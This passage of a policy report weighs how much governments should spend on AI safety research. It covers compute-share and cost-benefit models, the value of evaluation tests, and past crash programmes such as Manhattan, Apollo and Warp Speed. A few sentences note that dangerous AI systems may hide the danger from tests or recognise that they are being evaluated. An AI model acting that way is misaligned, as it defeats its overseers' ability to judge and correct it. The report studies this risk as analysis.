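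A third approach is to require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Gan reports that Anthropic, using best-effort labels, estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares for both customers and transparent safety research.

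A required share works well for experiments that need the newest models, which outsiders often cannot run, but poorly for independent checking, because the company still directs the work. A levy is better for independent checking and worse for those experiments, so a government might reasonably use both.

### Should the computing power come from customers?

A company required to devote a share of its computing power to safety has to take that power from something else. Gan models one AI company that can take it either from customers or from research into more capable models. At full speed, the company uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts, while its total computing power doubles every six months.

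More safety research reduces the danger, with diminishing returns. Half of the company's safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from activities such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. At any moment, the chance of catastrophe per month is

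(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of operating for a month at a given capability level, k is the danger of each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by about 0.69 halves all later danger, so early discoveries are worth more than late ones.

A regulator then minimises the total risk under two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no advance in capability can come more than a year late. Customers' benefits also have diminishing returns, so their share of computing power can fall by more than a fifth, from 45% to 35.2%, before their losses reach the 11.5% limit. The share for safety then rises to 14.8%.

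With the shares held constant, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the safety work early reduces it to 51%. Early on, the company has less computing power and weaker models, so customers lose less when it diverts some of that power to safety. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

Taking computing power for safety research from capability research slows progress. This gives safety researchers more time before each new danger arrives, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's main case, the benefit of the extra time is larger, and moving a little computing power from capability research reduces danger 25% more than moving the same amount from customers. Slower progress also delays better models and the time when capability research ends and its computing power can serve customers.

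If customers could use enough of that freed computing power to raise their share above 63.5%, it is therefore cheaper to take the computing power for extra safety research from their share. If their share would stay at 45%, some should come from capability research too.

Plausible changes to the model's assumptions reverse the answer. If capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, the company loses less by taking computing power for safety from research than from customers, however much customers could use later, because each percentage point taken from research causes less delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to purposes other than paying customers, and concludes that computing power for extra safety work there should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users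 and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. The answer also depends on the model's assumption about how quickly extra services lose value to customers.

The 75% figure comes from an AI Futures Project example and is not an estimate. A sceptic could use 5% instead, and the same source of computing power would still be cheaper. The result depends more on the assumption that safety research works. Gan sets its productivity to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would reduce danger less than taking the same computing power from customers.

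Gan also considers a regulator that has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. In ten of the 13 versions of the technology, safety work does not also advance capability, and fixing the shares early raises catastrophe risk by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with an informed choice from the same options. In the other three, safety work does advance capability, so it causes less delay and customers lose less. A regulator who knew this would require more of it. In the main case with full use of the freed computing power, not knowing can raise the risk by 5.9 percentage points.

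The model includes only one company, which obeys the rule and has no aims of its own, and a fixed deadline stands in for its rivals. Real companies would have an incentive to relabel capability research as safety research, and auditors would have trouble detecting this. Anthropic says it plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors but sets no amount of computing power for safety research. To enforce a minimum share, a government would need companies to keep much better records and auditors to have a reliable way to tell safety research from capability research.

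## How much spending could be justified?

Companies will underfund some research, but a finance minister still has to work out how much to spend on it. Governments usually judge other safety measures, such as crash barriers or limits on air pollution, by comparing their cost with the value of the lives they should save. Economists have applied the same method to AI. In the best-known analysis, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones of Stanford (2025) found that under most of the assumptions he tried, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year according to Gilson (2026), or about 31,000 times CAISSI's budget.

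The method depends on the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use roughly that figure. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year. Jones also notes that the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

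But $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the risk completely, and no available program would do that. The right amount to spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income, y, between consumption, c, and spending to reduce a one-time risk of extinction, x. If extinction does not happen, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life, which has a value of V. The person chooses x to maximise

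u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected future life. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, this condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million divided by the average American's annual consumption of $56,000 gives about 180. For a short calculation, Jones assumes a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, figures that he considers low. At that effectiveness, 1% more spending would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

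The full model allows for diminishing returns, since the first billion dollars should do more good than the hundredth. Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. To choose α, Jones asks what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem. In his baseline, the danger arrives after ten years, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of money could lower it below 0.5%.

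The table shows the best level of spending at the baseline and when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP each year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
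| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Because nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they do not mean there is a 65% chance that spending at least 1% of GDP is right. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

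### When the best answer is zero

The zeros come from a simple condition. Since returns diminish, if the first dollar is not worth spending, no later dollar is either. The first dollar reduces the risk at a rate of αφδ₀, so its benefit is αφδ₀βV. Its cost is the satisfaction a dollar of consumption would have brought, u′(y). The best choice is therefore to spend nothing when

αφδ₀ × βV / u′(y) < 1

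Jones simplifies this by replacing α with ξT, where T is the number of years until the danger arrives. The remaining terms, φδ₀βV / u′(y), are what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk. If W stands for that amount, the condition becomes

ξ × T × W < 1

To calculate W, Jones takes a 40-year-old with about 40 years left to live. When the danger arrives in ten years, 30 of those years will remain, which reduces the value of life from 180 to 135 years of consumption. Discounting reduces it further, to about 120. At the baseline, W is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, and the left side of the condition is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. This is above 1, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1%, W falls to 0.06 and the left side to 0.3, so the best choice is to spend nothing. Spending nothing is also best at a 1% risk if the money is one-fifth as effective as Jones assumes.

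The justified spending also changes quickly between these points. Solving Jones's equation for a risk of 0.25% gives spending of about 0.6% of GDP, compared with 8.3% at a risk of 0.5%. Two experts who put the risk at 0.5% and 0.1% might both call it very small, but the model justifies spending over $2 trillion a year at the first estimate and nothing at the second.

### How far to trust the numbers

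Jones's baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life it is based on. He writes that if a 1% risk arrives within a decade, people would pay a little over 10% of GDP a year to avoid it. Yet in his baseline, they pay 15.8% of GDP a year to remove only a third of that risk. Over ten years, that would cost each American about $134,000, for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

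The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income and spending in ten-year blocks but the value of life in single years of consumption, so a life counts for ten times as much as it should. Correcting this removes T from the condition for spending nothing. The left side at the baseline is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best level of spending is zero. Since the risk and the value of life enter the equation only as a product, the original answers return when the risk is ten times higher. The best level of spending is then 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Risks of 5% and 10% are the median answers, depending on the question, in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. The case for very large spending would therefore depend on trusting such surveys, which Jones had seemed able to avoid by starting from a 1% risk.

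The short calculation still holds, but it supports a smaller amount. Its 1.8% is best read as a share of one year's income, or about $1,000 per American in total. Spread over ten years, that would be around $33 billion a year, still thousands of times CAISSI's budget.

Jones's model covers everything society might do to reduce the risk, including precautions that companies pay for and output lost by slowing down, so none of these figures is a research budget. Nor can the model be used to work out how much of the total should go to research or come from taxes. The effectiveness figure is also an assumption, since no one has measured how much extinction risk spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

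Jones is fairly relaxed about this uncertainty. He told Gilson that he could not give an exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In slides from August 2025, he called a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, "straightforward to justify". One way to check such claims is to calculate how much a programme must lower the risk of extinction to be worth its cost. With 330 million Americans and $10 million a life, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth $3.3 billion. A $1 billion programme is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the risk by about three in ten million, and a $100 billion programme if it lowers it by three in 100,000. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, $100 billion would lower the risk by only a little over one in 100,000. But a small programme that picks the best projects could easily be more effective per dollar than an effort that takes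 up a sixth of the economy, so the case for the first billion is much stronger than the case for the first trillion.

### Objections to the model

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, admires Jones's willingness to tackle the question but doubts much of the framework. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he argues that the comparison with Covid-19 is weak because the pandemic was clearly killing people and the costs of responding were well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what a government would be buying. Lashkari also lists biases that could distort the surveys behind the probabilities, such as overconfidence and sensitivity to question wording.

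Another objection is to Jones's assumption that people spend part of their income on safety while AI develops at its own pace. Lashkari points out that most real proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Jones seems to agree, since his August slides suggest slowing down as one possible strategy. A slowdown would delay whatever good AI might do, and the model doesn't account for that delay.

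That cost could be huge or trivial. In earlier work summarised in the same slides, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. If extra consumption keeps adding a good deal to their happiness, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If it adds less and less, the limit falls to 2% or lower. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a much lower limit of 0.28%, even though it assumes that AI would raise growth to 30% a year.

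Much of this disagreement matters a great deal for a pause or for the compulsory shares of computing power that Gan studied, but little for research grants, which are small and barely delay anything.

Lashkari's objection about ambiguity applies to grants too. Jones treats the probability of extinction as a number that people could know, or at least average over. If the evidence is too thin for that, a cautious government might judge each option by the worst probability it considers plausible. This rule favours spending when the doubt is about the danger, but it favours keeping the money when the doubt is about whether the research would work, because in the worst case the spending achieves nothing. Lashkari also asks about catastrophes that do not kill anyone, such as a permanent concentration of political power. The value of a statistical life cannot capture these, so Jones's method may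 understate the case for spending.

### Counting only people alive today

Some advocates of spending on catastrophic risk appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this reasoning would justify too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, today's taxpayers should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, for example by paying for sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilisation. No democratic government could keep voters' support for such a policy. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending on catastrophic risk.

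Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package for the US government that would reduce the risks of engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in it. Across 330 million Americans, the reduction in risk would save about 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount the benefit at 7% a year, as though all of it came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans who are already alive, which is still more than the package would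 cost.

These choices are cautious except for the most important one, the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley do not show. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They consider this a modest claim and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but they offer it as a plausible judgement and say that a full defence would not fit in the chapter.

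AI safety research and governance account for up to $10 billion of the package, about 3% of the itemised costs, and most of the rest is for defence against pandemics. The pandemic spending has a second justification, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century and Covid-19 cost the US an estimated $16 trillion. AI has no comparable record of harm, so its share must be justified by the reduction in catastrophic risk alone. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 15 in a million. That is a small reduction, but there is no direct evidence that AI safety research would achieve it.

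Shulman and Thornley's approach also supports joint funding. On their most cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the US alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it spent.

### Research as a way to learn

Both calculations treat the danger as fixed and estimate how much to pay to reduce it. But much safety research, especially evaluation, helps people find out whether they need to act rather than directly making anything safer. Lashkari makes a related objection, that Jones's model has only one decision, whereas in reality people learn about the danger as they go.

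The value of information can be calculated. Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous system would cause a loss of 100. A precaution that costs 15 would prevent the loss. Without more information, the government should not take the precaution, because the expected loss is only 10.

Suppose that researchers offer a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems but also raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. The chance of a true alarm is 8% (10% × 80%) and the chance of a false alarm is 9% (90% × 10%), so the test raises an alarm 17% of the time. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 8/17, or 47%, and the precaution is clearly worth taking. Without an alarm, the chance is about 2%, and the precaution is not worth taking. On average, the government spends 17% × 15 = 2.55 on precautions and loses 10% × 20% × 100 = 2 to dangers that the test misses. The total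 is 4.55, compared with 10 without the test, so the test is worth 5.45.

An optimist who puts the chance of danger at 1% should pay nothing for the same test, because the result would not change what the optimist does. An alarm would raise the optimist's estimate to only 7.5%, which makes the expected loss 7.5, still less than the 15 that the precaution costs. A perfect test would be worth 0.85 to the optimist, because it would replace an expected loss of 1 with a 1% chance of paying 15, which costs 0.15 on average.

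The 80% test is also worth nothing to a pessimist who puts the chance of danger at 50%. The pessimist would take the precaution without the test, and would still take it after a clean result, because the remaining 18% chance of danger would be too high to ignore.

| Prior chance of danger | Action without a test | Value of the 80% test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No precaution | 0 | 0.85 |
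| 10% | No precaution | 5.45 | 8.50 |
| 15% | Either | 8.93 | 12.75 |
| 50% | Precaution | 0 | 7.50 |

The 80% test has value only for people who put the chance of danger between about 2% and 44%. It is most useful at 15%, where the government is torn between acting and not acting. An undecided government should therefore pay more for research than one that has already accepted either side's view.

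Optimists and pessimists can still agree to fund better tests, even though optimists worry mainly about false alarms and pessimists more about missed dangers. A test that catches 95% of dangerous systems and raises a false alarm for only 1% of safe ones would be worth 0.66 to the optimist and 5.3 to the pessimist. If each unit stands for £1 billion, even the optimist should be willing to pay up to £660 million for the test, about eleven times AISI's annual budget before the October increase.

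Research that could change either side's mind has the widest appeal, and it helps if both sides say beforehand which results would do so. Another frightening demonstration is unlikely to persuade the optimist if it is easy to explain away, and a reassuring score won't persuade a pessimist who can attribute it to the model recognising the test. Research that makes precautions cheaper also has fairly broad appeal. If the precaution cost 5 instead of 15, the pessimist would save 10 and a government that puts the risk at 10% would save 5, though the optimist would still not want it. Alignment research is harder to justify to optimists.

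The example assumes that everyone knows how accurate the test is. This is a serious weakness for AI, because the systems most likely to cause harm may also be the best at hiding the danger. If hiding reduced the detection rate from 80% to 50%, the test would be worth 2.9 instead of 5.45 at a 10% prior. A government that did not know the detection rate had fallen would also trust clean results more than it should.

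Economists also disagree about whether the need to learn about a technology's risks is a reason to adopt it slowly. Gan cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society learns about the risks as time passes, so it should adopt the technology gradually. Gan contrasts this with work by Joshua Gans in which people learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. Safety research can ease this conflict if it finds dangers in the laboratory that people would otherwise discover only by using the technology.

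### How much money could researchers use?

Even if a government accepted Jones's figures, it could not spend the money well straight away. The first round of the Alignment Project gives some idea of the demand for grants. It attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Reviewers shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. At the average grant of about £450,000, funding the other 41 would have cost roughly £18 million more. Funding every application would have cost about £360 million, and Jones's $100 billion is about 200 times that.

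The supply of experienced people is probably the tightest limit on spending. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Even where there is money to hire more juniors, each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality of the work drops, so organisations prefer people who need little supervision. The interviews are not a representative sample, and MATS Research has an interest in the subject. Juniors are not in short supply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, and reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some take fewer people than they have room for.

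A budget that grew steadily over several years would be easier to use well than a sudden increase, because it could pay for senior posts and give today's fellows time to become supervisors. But this would be slow, which is a drawback if the danger is close.

Computing power is easier to buy. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A US government pilot, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. A little more money could make a big difference to academics who have good ideas but few chips.

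Access to the models is harder to buy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that companies typically give outside evaluators limited access, technical information and time. More access would help evaluators miss fewer dangers, which the pessimist in the example needs before trusting a result that finds no danger. It would also place demands on the companies' staff and create a small risk of leaking trade secrets. AISI has priority access to leading models and more than 100 technical staff. Most university researchers have neither, and a larger grant would not oblige a company to give them access.

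## What happened when governments paid for a technology on a deadline?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon, each took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, slightly more than the third of 1% that Jones thinks is easy to justify for AI. Some American policymakers have cited both projects as evidence of what a concentrated effort on energy could achieve. But other programmes with money and a deadline produced much less.

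Five questions help explain why. Was the goal measurable enough for an outsider to tell whether the programme had reached it? Was the science ready, leaving mostly engineering to do? Who judged success? Could the government stop the programme, or at least drop its failing parts? Did the results arrive in time to be useful? These questions apply better to programmes that set out to build something than to those that set out to assess a danger.

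### The bomb and the Moon

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the two projects with the energy research that the US government funded after the 1973 oil embargo.

| Programme | Years | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
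| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $22bn | $4bn | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $98bn | $7bn | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, busiest years | 1975–1980 | $40bn | $7bn | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, whole period | 1974–2008 | $118bn | $3bn | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost more in total than Apollo, and about as much per year at its peak, yet most observers consider it less successful. One reason is that it lacked a single, clear goal. Anyone could see whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had come home. NASA's official aims for Apollo also included "preeminence in space", which is much harder to check, but the landing mattered most. Energy officials had to pursue diverse supplies, commercial success and a cleaner environment at once, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

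The customers also differed, because the government itself would use the bomb and the spacecraft, whereas firms and households had to choose to buy a new energy technology. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* make the same point about climate policy, which depends on many people and firms adopting many different technologies.

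Physicists knew by 1939 that uranium atoms could be split, but when the Manhattan Project began, nobody knew the best way to produce enough fuel for a bomb. The project therefore built both uranium plants at Oak Ridge and plutonium plants at Hanford. President Roosevelt gave final approval in December 1942, and the first test came 31 months later. The project cost $2.2 billion in 1940s dollars, about 15 times the original estimate, which covered only the years to 1944.

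The Manhattan Project is a poor model of democratic control. In February 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque for the project, though they knew almost nothing about it. The scientists who first pressed for the work feared a German bomb. The project met its technical goal, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. The work continued after the surrender, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

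In 2009, supporters of a "New Manhattan Project" for energy tried to supply the clear goals that energy research had lacked. Their bill set seven targets, including a solar plant of at least 300 megawatts that would produce electricity for 10 cents or less per kilowatt-hour. The House of Representatives rejected an amendment containing the bill by 256 votes to 172. Engineers could plan for the solar target. The fusion target, a self-sustaining reaction that could supply power on a large scale, was equally clear, but the science was not ready. Another target required a treatment that would keep radioactive waste harmless for 5,000 years, and no programme could run long enough to confirm that directly.

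### Several vaccines at once

A vaccine can take ten years or longer to develop, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In May 2020, the US health and defence departments began a joint effort to produce one against Covid-19 much faster. By February 2021, regulators had authorised two vaccines for emergency use, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Developers kept the traditional steps but overlapped some of them, for example by running phases of human trials alongside each other or alongside animal studies.

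Officials backed several vaccine candidates rather than trying to pick the winner in advance, and GAO notes that they chose ones that stimulate an immune response in different ways. Suppose each candidate has a 30% chance of success. One candidate alone will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of six succeeds is 88% (1 − 0.7⁶) if their chances are independent. Six versions of the same design would be much riskier, because one flaw could make all six fail.

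A second technique was to contract for doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Suppose a vaccine has a 50% chance of failing, and the $400 million factory for making it would be worthless if it did. A cautious company will wait for the trial results before building. If the government promises to buy $1 billion worth of doses once regulators authorise the vaccine, the company can expect $500 million in revenue on average, which is more than the factory costs (ignoring the cost of making each dose), so it has a reason to build early. If the vaccine fails, the company loses the $400 million and taxpayers owe nothing. The government can reduce the company's risk by paying for the factory itself, but then taxpayers bear the loss if the vaccine fails.

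Warp Speed did well on most of the five questions. Researchers had worked on related coronaviruses and on messenger-RNA vaccines for years, so much of the science was ready. Large clinical trials tested the vaccines and a regulator reviewed them, so the programme's managers did not have to evaluate their own work. Officials could drop a failing vaccine candidate without ending the programme. The government dissolved the programme at the end of 2021 and passed its duties to the health department, according to Inside Government Contracts' *New GAO Report HHS Faces Outstanding Issues as It Assumes Vaccine Responsibilities* (2022).

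The programme still missed its production target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Craven (2021) reported in *GAO: COVID-19 vaccine production falls short of January 2021 goal* that companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. That was about a fifth of the target, and just under a third of the 200 million they had contracted to release by the end of March. Because the goal specified a number and a date, auditors could report the shortfall within weeks.

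### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to strengthen the country's computer industry. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the plan was for researchers in companies and at a new institute, ICOT, to build large parallel computers and use them for AI. They chose logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Prolog was the best-known language of this kind.

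Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. The $500 million figure in Garvey (2018), *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, seems to come from a 1981 planning report.

The project's most concrete target was 100 million logical inferences (single steps of deduction) per second. The best Prolog systems reached about 40,000 when the project began. ICOT met the target, a 2,500-fold improvement, and the computer scientist David Warren called this "quite remarkable" in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, which he wrote as an invited evaluator in 1992.

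The speed target was a poor measure of what MITI wanted. In June 1992, the New York Times reported that the project had failed to produce technology that Japanese computer companies wanted, and that the government was willing to give the software away. Watkins reproduces the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. ICOT had put much of its effort into special-purpose machines, but ordinary commercial processors improved so quickly that some already matched its earlier models. Warren thought that commercial parallel computers running ICOT's software might soon come close to its newest machines too.

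The project also moved away from its original idea. When a Prolog program reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another rule. ICOT's researchers wanted many steps to run at once, so they built a language, KL1, that commits to the first rule whose condition holds. KL1 suited parallel machines but lacked Prolog's built-in search for solutions, and Warren thought it too low-level for most users.

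Accounts differ on whether the plan was too rigid. According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, officials divided the work into three stages, planned each in detail only at the end of the previous one, and tied the budget to what researchers had achieved. Warren objected that ten years of basic research cannot follow a plan with a fixed duration, set milestones and promised hardware. Both may be right, since officials could change the work between stages, but researchers were still building special-purpose machines in the last one.

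The arrangements for judging the project's success were weak. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) shows that the project's own research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, chaired the meeting at which ten foreign scientists gave their verdicts. The invitation described the foreign guests as people who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project. Shapiro (1992), one of the ten, compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, because speaker after speaker praised the project and asked for ICOT to continue. He added that such uniform opinions might be sensible, and most speakers did criticise the hardware. But the evaluators worked in a field that had benefited from the project, and some hoped to collaborate with ICOT. MITI had a separate working group of Japanese researchers to evaluate the project, though several came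 from organisations that had taken part. The project got a two-year follow-up, according to ICOT's *FGCS Digital Archive*.

ICOT's most lasting contribution was probably the engineers it trained. It employed about 100 young engineers, most on three-year assignments from companies. If those posts turned over every three years, some 300 people would have passed through in a decade and taken research experience back to industry. The New York Times put the number trained at hundreds, perhaps thousands, which presumably includes people in company laboratories. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri and colleagues (1997) conclude that a temporary institute with borrowed staff worked well in a country where researchers rarely changed employers, and that it helped knowledge spread. However, they doubt that the arrangement is a model for other projects.

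The project also changed research outside Japan. European officials feared that Japan would lead the computer industry, so they started their own programmes, ESPRIT across the European Community and Alvey in Britain. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, credits these programmes with linking companies and universities that had previously had little contact.

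### Strategic Computing

The American response was larger. Between 1983 and 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent an extra $1 billion on computer research in pursuit of machine intelligence, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). Robert Kahn, who ran the responsible office, pictured the programme as a pyramid in which better facilities would lead to better chips, then faster computers, then AI software, and finally intelligent machines. DARPA also promised each of the armed services something it could use: self-driving vehicles for the army, software to help navy commanders run a battle, and an electronic assistant for air force pilots.

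The layers never connected as planned. Managers repeatedly changed the goals, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. By the early 1990s the programme had become an effort to build faster computers, called "high performance computing". It produced technical advances, but not machine intelligence.

The science was not ready, although many people involved had thought it was. Veterans of the programme told Roland and Shiman that better chips and new computer designs had created a compelling opportunity. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of their book, suggests that the programme met bottlenecks no amount of management could remove. This is an awkward problem for any government, because the people best qualified to judge whether a field is ready for a large programme are often those who would receive the money.

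Researchers who stand to benefit from funding may also exaggerate its urgency. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, praised the Japanese project in a speech in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American computer science departments to warn of the threat it posed. Garvey argues that the alarm was misplaced, since the Japanese had no plans for commercial products, but that it helped win support for Strategic Computing. One person at a conference on the programme called it a success already because "We've got the money". Researchers with no stake in the programme would presumably have set a higher standard for success.

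In *Computer technology* (2003), a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic thought it misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure. Scientists judge research by using and citing it, customers judge products by buying them, and armies judge weapons in the field. The programme combined elements of all three, so no single test applied. Military systems also take 15 or 20 years to reach service. But Alic found few civilian spin-offs. Federal agencies or defence contractors bought 90% of the parallel computers that Thinking Machines, one of the programme's best-known companies, sold before it went bankrupt.

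Later events support his warning against a quick verdict, but they don't vindicate the plan. In the late 1980s, some researchers connected with Strategic Computing took an interest in "the new connectionism", which modelled computing on networks of brain cells. Roland and Shiman report that this interest faded before the programme ended. Neural networks of this general kind now underlie frontier AI. A funder in 1988 could not have known they would, which is a good reason to keep funding some approaches that are out of favour.

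DARPA had mixed success even with simple purchases. Its MOSIS service made experimental chips cheaper for many research groups to produce. According to Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*, a similar effort to get AI researchers the expensive computers they needed had much more mixed results. This and ICOT's experience suggest caution about buying specialised hardware for academics. Computing time on machines that someone else keeps up to date may hold its value better.

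### Synthetic fuels

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after the Iranian revolution pushed up oil prices. Synthetic fuels are substitutes for oil and gas made from materials such as coal. The corporation was to support large projects that companies would not fund alone because of technical, environmental or financial uncertainty.

Fuel output is easy to measure, and chemists had known how to make fuel from coal for decades, but the difficulty was the price. Oil prices had fallen markedly by 1986, and the U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed that year. The Congressional Research Service also blames environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. Some critics thought the large energy demonstrations of the period had too little connection with existing research or the market.

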